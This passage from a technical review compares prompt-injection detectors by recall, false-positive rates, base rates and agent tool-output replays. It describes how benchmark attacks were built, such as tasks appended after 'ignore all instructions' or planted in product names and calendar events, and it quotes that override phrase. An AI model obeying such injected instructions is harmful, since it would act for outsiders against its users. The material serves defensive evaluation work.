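| Hijacked tasks in documents | 30.7% (39.7%) | 30.7% (14.5%) | 3.3% (2.7%) |

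The 1% FPR did not hold on these documents. ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents, a larger share than it flagged of the hijacked ones, so a flag from it was weak evidence that a document was harmless. Changing the threshold would not help. When Biswas reset each detector's threshold to give a 1% FPR on these documents, recall on hijacked tasks was 0.7% for ProtectAI v2, 4.0% for the larger Prompt Guard and zero for the smaller one.

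A detector can also miss attacks because its threshold is too high, even when it scores most attacks above harmless documents. Biswas tested a general language model as a judge, with a threshold set in the same way, and it caught only 19.5% of the hijacked tasks. But its AUC on them was 0.909 and it flagged just 0.1% of the harmless documents, so a lower threshold would have caught many more attacks. Recall at one threshold can't distinguish the judge, which needs a new threshold, from ProtectAI v2, which needs new training because its AUC on the same attacks was 0.424.

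Biswas's main claim is that the detectors score the attacks they miss as almost certainly harmless. Severity, the average of (1 − score) over the missed attacks, was between 0.99 and 1.00 throughout. Most of this follows from the thresholds. The larger Prompt Guard has a threshold of 0.004, so every attack it misses scores below 0.004 and its severity has to exceed 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks had an average score of about 0.001 to 0.007, well below the relevant thresholds. A rule that sends borderline texts to a person for review would probably let most of these attacks through.

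The results are also limited because all the hidden instructions come from BIPIA and half of the test inputs were no longer than 19 tokens, much shorter than most emails. Recall was already below 50% on Deepset, where Biswas set the thresholds, so the change of source can't fully explain the misses.

ProtectAI v2 was also weak on indirect injection in Fomin's test on a wider set of sources. It caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but 8.0% of indirect injections, at an FPR of 4.2%. A detector released by the company Deepset caught over 99.9% of indirect injections, but it also flagged 82.4% of benign inputs. The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections at an FPR of 0.4%. Fomin's probe caught 20.5% at the same FPR, which contradicts the paper's general claim that probes catch the most indirect attacks at matched FPRs.

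Neither study is strictly LODO, because nobody retrained the released detectors. The detectors may have been trained on some of the test texts, in which case their recall on new sources would be even lower.

### Leaving out a whole kind of attack

A tester can leave out a method of attack instead of a dataset. In *MECHAUDIT-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran 40 attack mechanisms in eight categories against five open language models. They built a detector that reads a model's activations at many layers. It raises an alert if the activations resemble those of known attacks or differ enough from those of harmless text.

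When one attack mechanism was left out of training, the detector caught 81.1% (±2.3 points) of the attacks that used it, with a false positive rate of 0.70%. When a whole category was left out, it caught 78.1% (±5.3 points) of the attacks in that category, with a false positive rate of 0.66%. Given the margins of error, the three-point difference in recall could be noise.

This small gap is consistent with Fomin's large one. Both of Guo and colleagues' figures are for unseen mechanisms, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much recall the detector loses when it moves from familiar attacks to new ones. Fomin made a similar comparison, between leaving out one dataset and leaving out its whole category, and average accuracy also fell by only 2.6 points. The large drop in Fomin's results came from leaving the test dataset out of training in the first place. Although the average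 changed little between the two conditions, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when both datasets of that kind were left out.

Guo and colleagues also ran all 40 mechanisms through one pipeline, using the same 500 base tasks. They kept training and test tasks apart, but the tasks share a style that remains when a mechanism is left out. When they left out the language model as well as the category, AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.915. The average is also less informative for an email assistant because only five of the 40 mechanisms are indirect injections.

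### How far to trust a LODO result

LODO treats each dataset as a separate source, which is sometimes wrong. Two datasets may come from the same author, templates or language model. If the tester leaves out only one of them, the detector still trains on similar data, and the result overestimates how well it detects attacks from new sources. Fomin recommends choosing datasets with different formats and kinds of attack, and checking them with a classifier that predicts which dataset an example came from. If the classifier keeps confusing two datasets, the tester should leave both out together.

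A LODO result can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the maker of the example detector runs LODO on five attack datasets and finds recalls of 92%, 88%, 70%, 55% and 45%. The mean is 70%, far below the audit's 97%. But if the two lowest figures come from password games and requests for forbidden content, they matter little for an email assistant, and the mean of the other three is 83%. If the 45% comes from the only email dataset, even 70% is too optimistic. The maker should therefore publish all five figures, and the company should look first at the datasets that most resemble its own traffic.

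The shipped detector trains on all five datasets, while each LODO test leaves one out of training. The shipped detector will therefore probably do better than the LODO figures on attacks in the styles of those datasets. For a style found in none of them, the LODO figures are the better guide, though five datasets are too few to predict performance on a new one precisely.

LODO also does not test the assumption about adaptive attackers. Fomin warns that a detector with a small gap may still fail against attacks designed to evade it.

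## Tests on harmless text: false alarms and base rates

A third of the texts in the example audit were attacks. Attacks make up a far smaller share of a working mailbox, so the same 1% false positive rate produces many more false alarms there for each attack caught.

### The example audit in a working mailbox

Suppose 10 of the 100,000 tool outputs the assistant receives each day contain an injection. The base rate, the share of all screened texts that are attacks, is then 0.01%. At 97% recall, the detector flags an average of 9.7 of the 10 injections. At 1% FPR, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless outputs. Precision falls from 98% in the audit to just under 1%, or 9.7 of about 1,010 flagged outputs.

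With π for the base rate, the calculation is

precision = π × recall / ( π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR )

Better recall barely changes the result. If the detector caught every injection, precision would still be about 1%. Lowering the FPR does much more:

| FPR | False alarms a day | Precision at 97% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 91% |

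True and false alerts are about equal in number at an FPR of 0.01%, a hundredth of the audited rate. The table overstates the number of true alerts at lower FPRs because it keeps recall at 97% in every row, although the higher threshold needed for a lower FPR would reduce recall.

The 10 injections a day are a guess. With 1,000 a day, precision at 1% FPR would be about 49%, and with one a day it would be 0.1%. There would be close to 1,000 false alarms a day in each case, so the company can plan for that workload without knowing how often attackers will write.

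The false-alarm rate also depends on what the detector's maker counted as one text. If the software splits a long document into pieces and keeps the highest score, every piece can cause a false alarm. With five pieces per document, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag 4.9% of harmless documents.

### The argument in intrusion detection

Security researchers met the same problem earlier, in software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive. The base-rate fallacy is to estimate that chance from the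 test's accuracy and ignore how rare the disease is.

Axelsson then imagines a site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day and each affects ten records, so 0.002% of the records belong to an intrusion. If the software detects all of the intrusion records and flags one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are genuine. If it detects only 70% of the intrusion records, 58% of its alarms are still genuine. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system far more than the detection rate does.

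Axelsson was concerned about the security officer who has to read the alarms. He knew of no experiments on how people respond to false alarms from intrusion detectors, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. He inferred that most operators would have lost all faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. If that holds for email, a 0.01% FPR is still too high, because half the alarms at that rate are false. However, he was extrapolating from other industries, and he asked for more research on the question.

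If nobody reads an email assistant's alerts and the software drops whatever the detector flags, precision matters less to the company than the 1,000 harmless messages it loses each day. Shire and Kim note that these losses are final because a blocked text never reaches the model, whereas a user can often reword a request that a language model refused. If a person does review the alerts, at a minute each, the company pays for nearly 17 hours of reading a day to find about ten injections.

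### How many harmless texts a test needs

The example audit is too small to show that a detector has an FPR near 0.01%. Its 20 false alarms among 2,000 harmless texts give a Wilson interval for the FPR of about 0.65% to 1.5%, or 650 to 1,500 false alarms a day. A detector with a true FPR of 0.01% would usually flag none of the 2,000 texts. But by the rule of three, zero false alarms would also be consistent with an FPR of up to 0.15%, which would mean 150 false alarms a day and a precision of 6%.

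The maker needs about 30,000 independent harmless texts with no false alarms to bring that upper limit down to 0.01%. A detector whose true FPR is exactly 0.01% would pass this test only 5% of the time, and one with half that FPR would pass 22% of the time. Estimating the rate takes even more texts. Ten false alarms among 100,000 texts give an interval of about 0.005% to 0.018%, and 100 among a million give 0.008% to 0.012%. Near-duplicates reduce the effective sample size, as they do for attacks, so 30,000 copies of a few newsletters would prove very little. The assistant receives 100,000 outputs a day, so live traffic is the obvious place to measure such a low rate.

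### Comparing detectors at very low FPRs

Jacob and colleagues built a benchmark and a detector, both called PromptShield, around the base-rate problem. They consider a model provider that screens everything its customers send. Much of that traffic is chat, which they treat as harmless because users are unlikely to attack themselves. They doubt any provider would want a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use.

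The benchmark combines chat requests with application data, which pairs a developer's instruction with input text. Jacob and colleagues made attacks by adding a second task to the input, either on its own, after a request to ignore the earlier instructions, after a fake answer to the original task, or after both. They also included attacks from a hacking contest and from another research framework. The training and evaluation halves use different datasets, and they introduce the injected task with different phrases so that a detector can't succeed by memorising "ignore all instructions".

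They then compared detectors on about 24,000 texts. The results date from early 2025, and Meta has since replaced the version of Prompt Guard they tested. InjecGuard is a detector trained to raise fewer false alarms.

| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
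| PromptShield (DeBERTa) | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

The two PromptShield versions differ by only 0.022 in AUC, but the larger one caught more than twice as many attacks at 1% FPR. Prompt Guard and Fmops had nearly equal recall at that rate despite an AUC gap of 0.12. The DeBERTa version's 0% in the last column means no threshold below the maximum score brought its FPR down to 0.05%.

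At a 0.1% FPR, the Llama version, the best detector in the comparison, would catch 6.5 of the example mailbox's 10 daily injections and raise 100 false alarms, for a precision of 6%. At 0.05%, it would raise 50 false alarms and miss more than half of the injections, so false alarms would still far outnumber correct ones.

Meta had reported 71% recall at 1% FPR for Prompt Guard on its own tests, compared with 12.8% here. Some of PromptShield's lead probably comes from its training data, because Jacob and colleagues built its training attacks in the same four ways as most of the evaluation attacks. They also set every detector's threshold on the evaluation texts, and write that they should have used separate validation texts. The lowest FPRs are imprecise because an FPR of 0.05% would mean only 12 false alarms even if all 24,000 texts were harmless. The benchmark also leaves out tool calls,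 which supply most of the text an email assistant's detector will screen.

They also trained a second version of the detector without any chat data and set both versions' thresholds to give a 0.05% FPR on application data. On chat, the version trained with chat data had an FPR of 0.06%, compared with 0.32% for the version trained without it. However, its recall on application data was lower, at 53.7% compared with 70.9%. A provider with a lot of chat traffic would therefore want the version trained with chat data, while the email company would do better with the other.

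### Trigger words

Some harmless texts are much more likely than others to set off a detector. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) uses the term "over-defence" for flagging a harmless sentence because it contains a word common in attacks. Attackers often write "ignore", so a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of attack. When Li and Liu gave ProtectAI v2 a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, it classified the question as an injection and put most of its attention weight on "ignore".

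They built a test set called NotInject to measure the problem. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless texts, and computed for each word *w*

Δ*r*(*w*) = rank in harmless texts − rank in attacks

The most frequent word has rank 1, so a large positive difference marks a word common in attacks and rare elsewhere. A language model and three human reviewers removed unsuitable candidates. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining trigger words, with 113 sentences for each count. After another automatic check, people reviewed all 339 sentences.

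Four open detectors (Deepset, Fmops, Prompt Guard and ProtectAI v2) each labelled fewer than 60% of the NotInject sentences correctly. Every sentence is harmless, so their false positive rates were above 40%. Li and Liu compare this accuracy with the 50% that random guessing would achieve, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%, so NotInject results need to be reported alongside recall. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, and Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, did well on NotInject but caught too few attacks to be reliable.

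To reduce over-defence in their own detector, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing combinations of the flagged tokens and added these to the training data. The resulting detector, InjecGuard, averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless texts and NotInject. However, GPT-4o-mini also wrote the NotInject texts, and both sets were built around one, two or three chosen words, so part of the gain may come from training on texts in the same style.

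According to Shire and Kim, NotInject's creators acknowledge that it may underestimate over-defence on realistic prompts from varied domains. It is also small, with only 339 sentences. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives newer results for several general safety models. Granite's FPR rose from 1.8% on sentences with one trigger word to 10.6% on those with three, while Qwen3Guard and WildGuard stayed below 4% throughout. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, raised no false alarms. By the rule of three, zero in 339 is still compatible with an FPR as high as 0.9%, or about 900 false alarms a day in the example mailbox.

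### Security-related text

People also write about attacks without making them. An IT department may circulate a warning about prompt injection, or a developer may ask for help with an assistant's instructions. Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench, published in 2026, partly to test detectors on such texts. They trained three detectors, one based on word counts and two fine-tuned from the language models DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They also tested two released injection detectors, ProtectAI v2 and DeBERTa-PI, and two models with broader safety aims, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3.

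Shire and Kim's harmless stress set has 1,472 texts. Of these, 872 come from three public collections of instructions and conversations, which they filtered for topics such as security and system prompts (an application's standing instructions to its model). They wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks as closely as possible while remaining harmless. A second annotator checked whether 200 texts were harmless and agreed with the first on 199.

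The table gives the FPR on each group next to F1 on the benchmark's main test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). All seven detectors ran at their default settings or a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | F1, main test | FPR, public security text | FPR, purpose-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
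| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

DeBERTa has the best F1 and would do well in an ordinary audit. When Shire and Kim set its threshold to flag 1% of the harmless texts in the main test, it caught 98.4% of the attacks, slightly more than the detector in the example audit. But at a threshold of 0.5, it flagged almost a third of the security-related texts from public sources.

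Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections makes over-defence worse, because the two broader models flagged less of the stress set than their own detectors did. ProtectAI v2 doesn't fit this account very well, since it is a specialised injection detector but had the lowest FPR of all seven on the public texts.

These are all stress-test rates. Shire and Kim selected or wrote the texts because of their subject, and they warn that neither FPR column predicts the rate in a deployed system. The deployed rate depends on how much of the traffic concerns security. DeBERTa flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless texts and 31.4% of the public security-related ones. If these two rates held in a mailbox, the overall FPR would be about 1.5% if 1% of the mail was about security, and 4.3% if 10% was. The same detector might therefore suit a florist but flag too much harmless mail for a security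 company.

Even the lower false-alarm rate on ordinary text leads to poor precision when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculate that DeBERTa, at a threshold chosen for the best F1, has a precision of 89% if one text in ten is an attack and 7% if one in 1,000 is. At the example mailbox's rate of one in 10,000, the same calculation gives about 0.7%.

#### Whether a different threshold helps

Shire and Kim set targets of at least 0.95 for F1 on the main test and at most 10% for FPR on the public security-related texts. They trained each of their own three detectors five times and tried thresholds across the whole range. No threshold met both targets in any run. With F1 kept at 0.95 or above, the lowest average FPR was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for word counts and 27.7% for DistilBERT. This result doesn't cover the four released models.

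Changing the threshold has little effect because few of the harmless texts get intermediate scores. In one DeBERTa run, 62.8% of the harmless stress texts scored below 0.1 and 32.1% scored above 0.9. A threshold high enough to accept the high-scoring harmless texts would also let many attacks through. Rescaling the scores to make them better probability estimates doesn't help either, because it keeps the texts in the same order.

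The threshold that gave DeBERTa the best F1 on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five runs, which differed only in their random starting point. A developer who retrains a detector should therefore choose its threshold again, even if the data and method are unchanged.

#### Whether more training data helps

The next experiment added 419 harmless training examples similar to the purpose-written stress texts. DeBERTa's FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the purpose-written texts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public texts. DistilBERT's FPR fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the purpose-written texts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones, though the drop on the public texts could be random variation between runs. Smaller sets of 100 or more examples worked no worse on the public texts.

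The combined false positive rate for DeBERTa fell from 38.3% to 18.4%, so a maker who published only that figure would appear to have halved its false alarms. The result is also a reason to doubt that InjecGuard's gain on NotInject would carry over to real mail. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples from the public sources themselves, which might work better.

#### What sets the detectors off

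Phrases that resemble instructions account for much of the over-blocking. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of public texts with wording such as "act as" or "imagine you are", and 24.7% of those without it. After Shire and Kim controlled for this wording, a text's source still had a smaller effect.

The word-count model is simple enough to inspect, and the words it weighted most heavily towards "attack" included "tool", "internal", "system" and "guidelines", all common in office email. Shire and Kim think the two language models may have learned similar associations, but they haven't tested this. Hand-written keyword rules, which they included for reference, caught 3.5% of the attacks in the main test and flagged 22.9% of the harmless stress texts.

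### Other subjects and formats

A new subject can affect recall, the FPR or both. Shire and Kim tested DistilBERT and the word-count model on medical, legal, financial and programming texts, with 250 harmless texts and 250 generated attacks in each domain. On code, DistilBERT's recall was 43.5% and its FPR was 2.9%. The word-count model caught 91.6% of the same attacks. On legal text, the word-count model had 96.8% recall but an FPR of 25.2%. DistilBERT's FPR on legal text averaged 25.4% but varied widely between training runs.

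DistilBERT raised few false alarms on code, so an operator who watched only for those would think it was working well there. The word-count model flagged a quarter of the harmless legal texts, which came from court records, so a law firm using it would notice the problem at once. Both models had FPRs below 0.2% on medical text, so an average over the four domains would not accurately describe any one of them.

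Formatting alone can also raise the FPR. Shire and Kim put 333 texts from the harmless stress set inside JSON fields, a format many tools use for output. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of the results, and 91.8% when they instead added an opening that resembled a system prompt. The original texts were already difficult, so these figures don't apply to ordinary mail in JSON. An email company whose tools return JSON should still include that format in its tests.

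### Similar recall with very different FPRs

In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) tested detectors for assistants that look up passages in a document collection before answering. One language model generated the test texts, and Rai kept the 659 whose labels a second model confirmed. 342 of these were harmless.

| Detector | Recall | FPR |
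|---|---|---|
| Rai's own detector | 99.4% | 2.6% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Keyword rules | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% |

Prompt Guard has slightly higher recall than ProtectAI v2. But if these FPRs held in the example mailbox, Prompt Guard would flag about 69,000 harmless outputs a day and ProtectAI v2 about 7,000.

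Rai argues that Prompt Guard raises false alarms because it reads the passage without the user's question. An instruction to delete all previous output is normal in a manual for a disk utility but suspicious in a news article. Rai's detector reads both the question and the passage, but its false-positive rate rose only from 2.6% to 3.8% when Rai blanked out the question. Most of its advantage on this test therefore comes from something else, probably from training on texts by the same generator. The question mattered more in a test of 120 pairs of texts, where each pair had the same sentence in one harmless and one hostile setting. Rai's detector labelled both texts correctly in 75% of the pairs, compared with 54% for ProtectAI v2 and 9% for Prompt Guard.

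The 69% may also depend on how Rai read Prompt Guard's output. The model has separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, and Jacob and colleagues found that it gave the injection label to harmless inputs such as "hello!". After consulting the model's developers, they counted only the jailbreak label and measured an FPR of 2.9% on their texts at the default threshold. If Rai counted both labels, that could explain many of the false alarms.

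The sample is too small to establish a low false-positive rate. Rai gives a 95% interval of 1.4% to 4.9% for the new detector, which would mean 1,400 to 4,900 false alarms a day in the example mailbox.

Rai, Li and Liu, and Shire and Kim all tested the same version of ProtectAI's detector, so their results show how much the FPR depends on the harmless text:

| Harmless texts | FPR of ProtectAI v2 |
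|---|---|
| Rai's generated passages | 7.0% |
| Public security-related texts in PIDS-Bench | 8.3% |
| NotInject | over 40% |
| Purpose-written texts in PIDS-Bench | 41.0% |
| Reformatted stress texts in PIDS-Bench | 45.3% |

An email company can't take its expected false positive rate from any of these rows, because none of the collections consists of tool outputs from a working agent.

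## Replaying an agent's own tool outputs

Liu ran fifteen detectors on text returned by the tools of two simulated agents to test whether scores on public benchmarks predict how a detector behaves inside an agent. A detector's false-alarm rate on one agent's outputs predicted its rate on the other's fairly well, but recall on one agent predicted recall on the other much less well.

### How the replay works

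An agent chooses its own tool calls, so two runs of the same task can produce different outputs, and someone would have to read each output to label it. Liu did not use an agent. Two public benchmarks list the tool calls that solve each task, so a script can make those calls and save the outputs without a language model.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat service, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks such as summarising a day's appointments. The second benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. The replay has five steps.

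1. Make each task's correct tool calls in the clean environment and save every output exactly as the agent would receive it. Nobody has planted an attack, so all of these outputs are harmless.
2. Write an attack into the places an outsider could control, such as the description of a calendar event.
3. Make the same calls again.
4. Compare each output with its clean version. Label it injected if it changed and harmless if it did not.
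5. Score the outputs with each detector.

Liu first tried a seemingly simpler method, searching the outputs for the attack string, but it found no match for one attack, a multi-line message that poses as the user. AgentDojo presents tool outputs in YAML, a text format for structured data, and the conversion breaks long messages over several lines and alters some characters. The search therefore labelled every output containing that attack harmless, and a detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

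The comparison in step 4 only works if a tool returns the same text in both runs. The simulated tools do, but a live email search might pick up a new message between runs, and the script would label that output as injected. The company in the example audit would need a frozen copy of a test mailbox.

### The test texts

| Source | Harmless | Injected | Where the attack sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 585 | 432 | Text that outsiders can write, such as event descriptions |
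| τ-bench | 1,533 | 584 | Product names in the retailer's catalogue |
| BIPIA | 1,200 | 2,435 | Emails, tables and answers to coding questions |

τ-bench contains no attacks, so Liu added instructions from InjecAgent to the product names, which a marketplace seller could write. BIPIA is an ordinary injection benchmark rather than a record of an agent's tools. Its creators divide the attack strings into a training half and a test half, and the main results use only the test half.

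The detectors date from 2023 to 2026. Liu also tested two general language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as judges, giving them both the user's request and the tool output. The Llama model's training data ends six months before AgentDojo's release, so it can't have memorised the benchmark.

### Recall at a 1% false-positive rate

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
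| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |

PIGuard is a later release of Li and Liu's InjecGuard, and the two gave identical scores on every text. A company that chose its detector by BIPIA results would pick PIGuard, which caught about one in fifty AgentDojo injections.

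At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's attacks, with an FPR of 20.0%. But like Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector, it gives some harmless texts extremely high scores, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also misses the attacks. In one banking task, PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a tool's confirmation message, "Password updated." ProtectAI v2 had the same problem, and its recall fell from 58.6% at the default threshold to 0.5% at a higher one.

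#### Comparing the rankings

Kendall's τ, which has nothing to do with τ-bench, measures how well two rankings agree. For every pair of detectors, one checks whether both benchmarks put them in the same order:

τ = ( pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders ) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Fifteen detectors form 105 pairs. The order was the same on BIPIA and AgentDojo for 53 pairs and opposite for 52, so τ is 1/105, or 0.01. The detector that ranks higher on BIPIA therefore has the higher recall on AgentDojo about half the time, as it would by chance.

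The agreement (τ) was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. Liu notes that none of the three values is statistically significant, but fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. If two rankings were unrelated, τ would still be at least 0.38 from zero about one time in twenty. Seven of the detectors each caught less than 5% of BIPIA's attacks, so they are nearly tied and their order means little. The large reversals are better supported. PIGuard's 95% interval for recall is 93.1% to 96.1% on BIPIA and 0% to 4.4% on AgentDojo.

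#### Attacks with other goals

All of AgentDojo's attacks are designed to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also includes attacks that inject an unrelated task and attacks that change the answer to the user's question. PIGuard caught 93% of the unrelated-task attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Prompt Guard 1 came next with 39%, and no other detector or judge exceeded 20%.

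The Qwen judge caught 61% to 69% of BIPIA's code attacks but only 1% of those that altered the user's answer. It used Liu's prompt, which is about actions and unrequested tasks, and might have caught more with a different question. Recall on AgentDojo therefore covers only attacks that aim at actions. An attacker could also tell an email assistant to misreport a message's contents, and these results give little reason to expect a detector to notice.

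### From false alarms to blocked tasks

A task can need many tool outputs, and one false alarm may be enough to stop it. If false alarms are independent and a task needs *k* outputs, the chance of at least one is

P(blocked) = 1 − (1 − FPR)*ᵏ*

At a 1% FPR, the detector blocks a task with ten outputs 9.6% of the time. To block only 1% of such tasks, it needs an FPR of about 0.1%.

False alarms are rarely independent, because similar outputs tend to get similar scores. Suppose the example company's 100,000 daily outputs belong to 10,000 tasks of ten outputs each. The 1,000 or so daily false alarms at a 1% FPR would block about 960 tasks if they were independent but only 100 if they all fell in the same few tasks. A company therefore has to count blocked tasks directly. Liu did this at the detectors' default thresholds:

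| Detector | FPR, ordinary text | FPR, AgentDojo outputs | AgentDojo tasks blocked | FPR, τ-bench outputs | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
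| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard flagged almost as many outputs but would have stopped fewer tasks, because its false alarms more often fell within the same task.

Debenedetti and colleagues had already tested ProtectAI's detector with a working GPT-4o agent on the same benchmark, ending the task whenever the detector flagged an output. They found too many false positives, and the agent completed a significantly smaller share of tasks, which supports the replay's result. Other set-ups may lose fewer tasks. If the software drops only the "Password updated." message, for example, the password has still changed and the agent may be able to continue.

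The ranking by FPR was fairly stable between the two agent benchmarks, with a τ of 0.67. Of the 105 pairs of detectors, 83 kept their order, 15 reversed it and 7 were tied on at least one benchmark. The rates themselves were less stable, with Prismor's rising from 6.5% to 46.2%. A company can therefore use one agent's outputs to rule out the worst detectors, but not to predict how many false alarms it will get.

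Flag rates on ordinary prose were a poor guide to flag rates on tool outputs, even to their order. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages in Liu's sample, far below its rates on tool outputs. An audit that used only email text could miss those higher rates.

Even the best rows could mean hundreds of false alarms a day in the example mailbox. No false alarms among 339 AgentDojo outputs could still mean about 900 a day, as with NotInject's 339 sentences, and Horizon-Labs's 0.7% false-alarm rate on τ-bench would mean about 700.

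#### Layout and labels

Some false alarms come from the layout of the output. Removing the YAML field names lowered PIGuard's FPR on AgentDojo from 20.0% to 6.7% and left its recall almost unchanged. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and labeling the text as a tool result lowered its FPR on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%.

Such changes are easy for operators to make, but they do not fix a detector that is bad at ranking attacks above harmless outputs. Without the field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

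Giving Sheltron the user's request raised its AUC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its recall at a 1% false positive rate from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation does not describe using it this way.

### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard's results on BIPIA had attracted attention before the replay. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a November 2025 post from the company Mozilla.ai, reported recall of 96% on BIPIA's emails and 94% on its tables. The post described indirect injection as an "out-of-distribution" task for the detectors it compared, meaning it was unlike their training data. Washington University in St. Louis announced in *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* that the model had ranked first.

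PIGuard's developers had published its training data, so Liu could search it for BIPIA's texts. The data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, with the surrounding emails, tables and code answers. They included 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of its clean emails, but none of the attacks in the test half.

Training on one half of a benchmark and testing on the other is normal practice, and the 95.1% is a legitimate same-source result. But it is little evidence of performance on other sources, and leave-one-dataset-out tests show why. Separating the halves made hardly any difference here, since PIGuard's recall was 97.9% with attacks from both halves in the test.

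The Mozilla.ai comparison also took its harmless texts from a collection of prompts instead of from BIPIA. PIGuard's precision on the email test was 79%, which implies an FPR of about 26% on those prompts. Liu measured an FPR of 0.2% on BIPIA's own harmless texts. PIGuard therefore separated attacks from harmless text almost perfectly when both came from BIPIA, which it had trained on, but much less well when the harmless text came from elsewhere.

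#### Seen and unseen attacks

PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. Liu could therefore compare attacks PIGuard had trained on with attacks it had not, in a setting new to PIGuard, the τ-bench product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of outputs containing one of the other attacks.

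Horizon-Labs, by contrast, had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks. Its developers publish the script that assembles its training data, which includes five datasets of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched those five and found no attack strings from BIPIA or InjecAgent and no AgentDojo templates. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs in form, and that having seen the attack strings matters less.

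#### How far the evidence supports this

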